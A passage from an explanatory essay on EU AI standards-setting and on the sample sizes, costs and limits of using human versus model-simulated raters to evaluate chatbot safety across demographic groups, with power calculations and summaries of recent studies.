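Industry and its defenders answer that writing technical specifications takes people who build the systems, because the companies that must follow the standards will know whether a test is feasible. Large companies also want European standards to stay close to international ones so that they can use one set of procedures in many markets. Giorgi, a critic, grants that laws would become even more complex if they had to contain every technical detail. The Commission also has limited capacity. About a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts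 in February 2025, and writing the standards would take far more people than commenting on them.

This reply is convincing for test methods and much less so for thresholds. Engineers are the right people to decide how to test shortlisting software for a gap between men and women, and how many applications a reliable test needs. The Commission could set the largest permitted gap in a page or two and leave the measurement to JTC 21. The Commission's own checklist already supports this division. Under it, a standard should neither interpret the law nor leave room for arbitrary choices, and a committee can meet both conditions only if somebody else has decided what "acceptable" means.

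If the Commission made those choices instead, the membership of JTC 21 would matter less, but the same question would arise about the people the Commission consults. Developers had better access to the chairs of the code than anyone else did. The Advisory Forum, which has a balanced membership, could give the Commission an opinion on each threshold, but the Commission could disregard it.

Meanwhile, the Commission is trying to change the whole system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports proposals from October 2026 to make standardisation faster and increase the representation of smaller companies. Smaller companies may well oppose large ones, for example over standards that only a firm with a compliance department can follow. But they also sell AI systems, and the people those systems reject or monitor would gain a seat only if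 the reform covered them too.

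## What a wider panel costs, and whether simulated raters can replace it

Consumer groups and unions struggle to pay for a single seat on JTC 21. A developer that wants to know how different groups judge its chatbot has to pay dozens of people from each group, because small samples of raters differ by chance. Language models can be prompted to answer as people of any background for a tiny fraction of the price, and some researchers have proposed using them in place of human raters.

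### How many raters it takes

Suppose members of one group would flag 30 per cent of a chatbot's replies as unsafe, and members of another would flag 40 per cent. The developer doesn't know this and wants a study that will probably detect the difference. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance (the study's "power") of detecting a real one.

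Assume for now that all ratings are independent, with *n* from each group. If the groups didn't really differ and both flagged 35 per cent of replies, the measured gap would vary around zero with a standard error of √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / *n*). Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors 5 per cent of the time, so the developer should announce a difference only above that level. To get above it 80 per cent of the time, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, this time calculated from the groups' real rates:

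0.10 = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / *n*) + 0.84 × √((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / *n*)

Solving this gives about 356 ratings per group. A smaller gap requires far more, about 1,470 per group if the rates were 35 and 40 per cent.

In practice the ratings aren't independent, because each person gives many of them and a strict rater tends to be strict on all of them. Suppose the intraclass correlation within a rater is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the variation in ratings comes from differences between raters. Here, raters' flagging rates would typically lie about 15 percentage points above or below the average.

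The formula for judges with correlated errors also applies to ratings from one person. If a rater's 50 ratings correlate at 0.1, their average has 0.1 + 0.9/50, or 0.118, of the variance of a single rating. If the ratings were independent, it would have 1/50, or 0.02. The developer needs 0.118/0.02, or 5.9, times as many ratings as it would if they were independent, which is about 2,100 per group, or 42 raters giving 50 each.

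| Ratings per rater | Times more ratings needed | Ratings per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 356 | 356 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 676 | 68 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 2,100 | 42 |
| 350 | 35.9 | 12,780 | 37 |

Fifty ratings from one person count as about 8.5 independent ones, and one person's ratings can never count as more than ten. The developer therefore needs at least 36 people per group, however many ratings each person gives. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. At 0.05 the developer would need 25 raters per group giving 50 ratings each, and at 0.2 it would need 77.

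Thirty groups, formed by combining gender, age and ethnicity as DIVE did, would need about 1,260 raters and 63,000 ratings. That is enough only to compare two groups chosen in advance. Thirty groups make 435 pairs, and at a 5 per cent significance threshold about 22 of those pairs would appear to differ even if no groups really did. The most cautious common correction divides the threshold by 435, which raises the requirement to roughly 3,500 raters. DIVE ended up with about 21 usable raters in each of its 30 groups, so even without this correction it could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more between two groups.

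### Three to five raters per item

Most evaluation datasets have three to five raters per item, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). That may be enough for an overall comparison, since five ratings on each of 1,000 replies make 5,000 ratings, but it depends on how many different people gave them. If the same five people rated everything, their 5,000 ratings would be worth at most 50 independent ones.

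Three to five raters can't show whether two groups disagree about a particular reply, because each person can usefully rate it only once. Detecting a 10-point gap on a single reply would take 356 people from each group. Even the study with 1,260 raters would collect only about two ratings from each group per reply if it spread them over 1,000 replies.

Pandita and colleagues used real data to test the effect of having the same people rate several items. They drew many samples from three sets of human ratings and checked whether each sample was enough to distinguish a model that matched the raters from one with 30 per cent of its answers randomly changed. In one dataset, 17,280 people rated social media comments in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for each person rating a whole batch, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight performance measures and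 doubled on three others.

The number of raters each item needs depends on the material. For the DICES chatbot conversations, the cheapest designs that worked used 40 to 100 raters per conversation. For the comments, one rater per comment was enough on half of the measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that, for a fixed number of ratings, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each can give more reproducible results.

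### Pricing the example

Pay varies too much between countries and employers for any one rate to be typical, so this example uses invented rates of $20 an hour for a lay rater and $150 an hour for a specialist. It assumes each rating takes a minute.

| Study | Hours of rating | Lay raters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 84 raters | 70 | $1,400 | $10,500 |
| Thirty groups, 1,260 raters | 1,050 | $21,000 | $157,500 |

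Recruiting and training raters adds to this. If it takes half an hour of paid time per person, the cost of the larger study rises by 60 per cent, to about $34,000 for lay raters and $252,000 for specialists. The developer will also have to discard some raters' work, and at the DICES team's rate of exclusion it would have to recruit almost 1,500 people to keep 1,260.

A large AI company could afford any of these sums, but a university laboratory or a patients' group might not. With specialists, finding enough of them is a bigger obstacle than paying them. OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists would fill only seven groups of 42. A developer can save most of the money by comparing only the groups likely to disagree about a particular harm, and it will have to do this if it wants specialists.

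### When a model can stand in for a rater

The best recent case for replacing human raters comes from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a test of whether a model is good enough. For each item, the test draws three human ratings and replaces one with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used for DICES, with and without the replacement, over many random samples. By default, the model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than a tenth.

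They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35 per cent). When each model was given its best prompt, that rose to 95 (47 per cent), although trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the model raised the panel's agreement, which suggests it was a better choice than another person from the same pool.

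One dataset, of simple pictures, had known answers. On it, eight of the nine model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when the correct answers are known.

The results were worse on social judgements. No model passed on hate speech or persuasion with the standard prompt. On the DICES conversations, ten of the 11 models tested lowered the panel's agreement.

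Omar and colleagues also simulated a pool in which a larger and a smaller group held different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. A developer could therefore replace a mixed panel with a model that passes the test but ignores the minority.

Their remedy is to run the test on each group's ratings separately. This needs at least three human ratings per item from each group, and about 100 items are often enough, so thirty groups would supply roughly 9,000 ratings, a seventh of the 63,000 in the full study. If the model passed, it could then rate other replies of the same kind.

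But Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement among human raters has an alpha of at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model answering at random began to pass when alpha was below 0.1. In DICES, agreement among Asian women and among white women was well below 0.2, so the test couldn't show that a model was a fair substitute for either group.

### Models answering as other people

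Omar and colleagues asked models for their own ratings, whereas a simulated rater is a model prompted to answer as a person of a given background. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested how well this works using a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions on attitudes to change at work, engagement and performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, gender, education, job and sector, and asked the models to fill in the questionnaire as those people.

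The best model's simulated answers scored 0.81 for similarity to the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple statistical program with no language model, fitted to the other 163 employees, scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 employees, scored the same way against the whole sample, reached 0.89.

To see how group membership affects the models' answers, the researchers changed one line of each profile, such as "manager" to "non-manager", and ran the questionnaire again. The table gives the average change in the answers, in standard deviations of the real employees' scores.

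| Line changed | Change in models' answers | Difference between real employees |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial role | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44, but only 15 people had secondary education |
| Gender | 0.06 | No significant difference |

The models got the effect of a managerial role about right in both direction and size. They also matched the direction of the education difference, but this is weak support because the survey included so few less-educated employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė say that the models' gender effect has no basis in the human data. The survey is too small to rule out an effect of that size, though the models' changes matched the direction of the employees' differences only half the time, as guessing would.

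The models' answers showed false relationships more clearly than false group differences. The researchers picked seven chains in which one attitude might affect an outcome through a third factor. The employees' answers showed no significant effect in any of them, but the models' pooled answers showed significant effects in four. A typical simulated employee's answers also varied less across the questions, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real employee.

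The survey covers one topic, work, in one country, so it can't show how well models would imitate people judging a chatbot. The evidence on safety is older or thinner. Movva and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4's safety ratings of the DICES conversations tracked the raters' average better than the median human rater did. But when they asked it which of two ethnic groups found a conversation more unsafe, its answers were no better than chance. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model might do better. On most of the content moderation datasets in *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

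A developer could generate 42 simulated raters per group, or 42,000, for very little money. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė spent about $90 to $160 on their main run with all 37 models. With enough simulated raters, any difference in a model's assumptions about two groups becomes statistically significant. But this shows only how sure the developer can be of what the model assumes, and checking whether the assumption is correct requires human ratings.

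A developer can supplement a smaller human sample with model ratings. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the human data needed by more than half. If that limit also held for comparisons between groups, the developer would still need at least 21 human raters per group.

### Several models as a panel

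Some developers pool several companies' models, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 reasoning questions, comparing their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the set. At 0.39, the figure for the first set, nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2). All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, while fewer than one would have been expected if their errors were independent.

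The panel was no better than its best member, which clearly beat it on two of the three sets. By a rougher estimate, ten human raters on the same questions were worth four to six independent ones. Kohli's models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem seems to be worse among better models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. Each was right about 92 per cent of the time on a general test, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of similar models would be worth more than 1.8 independent judges.

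On 300 pairs of replies from a safety dataset, the three models matched the reference answers 71 per cent of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.60. Some of those errors may be reasonable differences of opinion, but if so, the models tended to differ from the reference answers on the same pairs. A reader could easily mistake their agreement for a consensus among independent reviewers.

Adding weaker models helped a little on the safety pairs. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to about three independent judges, and its majority was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the majority of the three models. With only 300 pairs, that gap could be due to chance. On the general test, the three models did better than the larger panel. Results also vary by task. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, estimated that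 its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each combination.

Averaging simulated people's answers also removes the differences they were supposed to supply. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of all 37 models for each employee, the similarity score fell to 0.56, lower than for any single model.

### Accuracy without representation

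If a question has a checkable answer, a model can in principle be a good panel member. A developer can score it on known cases, as Cooke scores experts, and keep it if it adds something the other members miss. A judge built from specialists' recorded standards, like Forum AI's, is at least based on real judgements.

On questions of harm, a model that replaces a human rater can only predict her answer, as some DIVE raters did when they guessed how other people would feel. Predictions that were accurate enough would be useful, but checking them requires ratings from people like her, and those ratings go out of date as language and events change.

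Someone who thinks that affected people are owed a say will object to simulated raters even if they predict human answers perfectly. The affected people didn't choose the simulated member and can't replace it, and it can't refuse the task, complain to a journalist or point out that the question is wrong. The developer writes its description, and the research survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that simulated raters are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and may exaggerate stereotypes. A developer that disliked the answers could reword the description until it got ones it preferred.

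Paid raters have little say in most rating work, as defenders of simulation can point out, so replacing them with models takes away less power than replacing a patient on an advisory board. But it also removes the evidence that would show a company its definition of harm was wrong. Users might not object, since those in Pan and colleagues' experiment rated algorithms and juries almost equally.

Simulated raters are more useful before a study than in place of one. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think they are good enough for a pilot that only needs the likely direction of an effect. They advise against using simulated raters to calculate how many people a study needs, because simulated people vary too little and the number would be too small. A developer could also use simulated raters to find confusing instructions before paying people to follow them.
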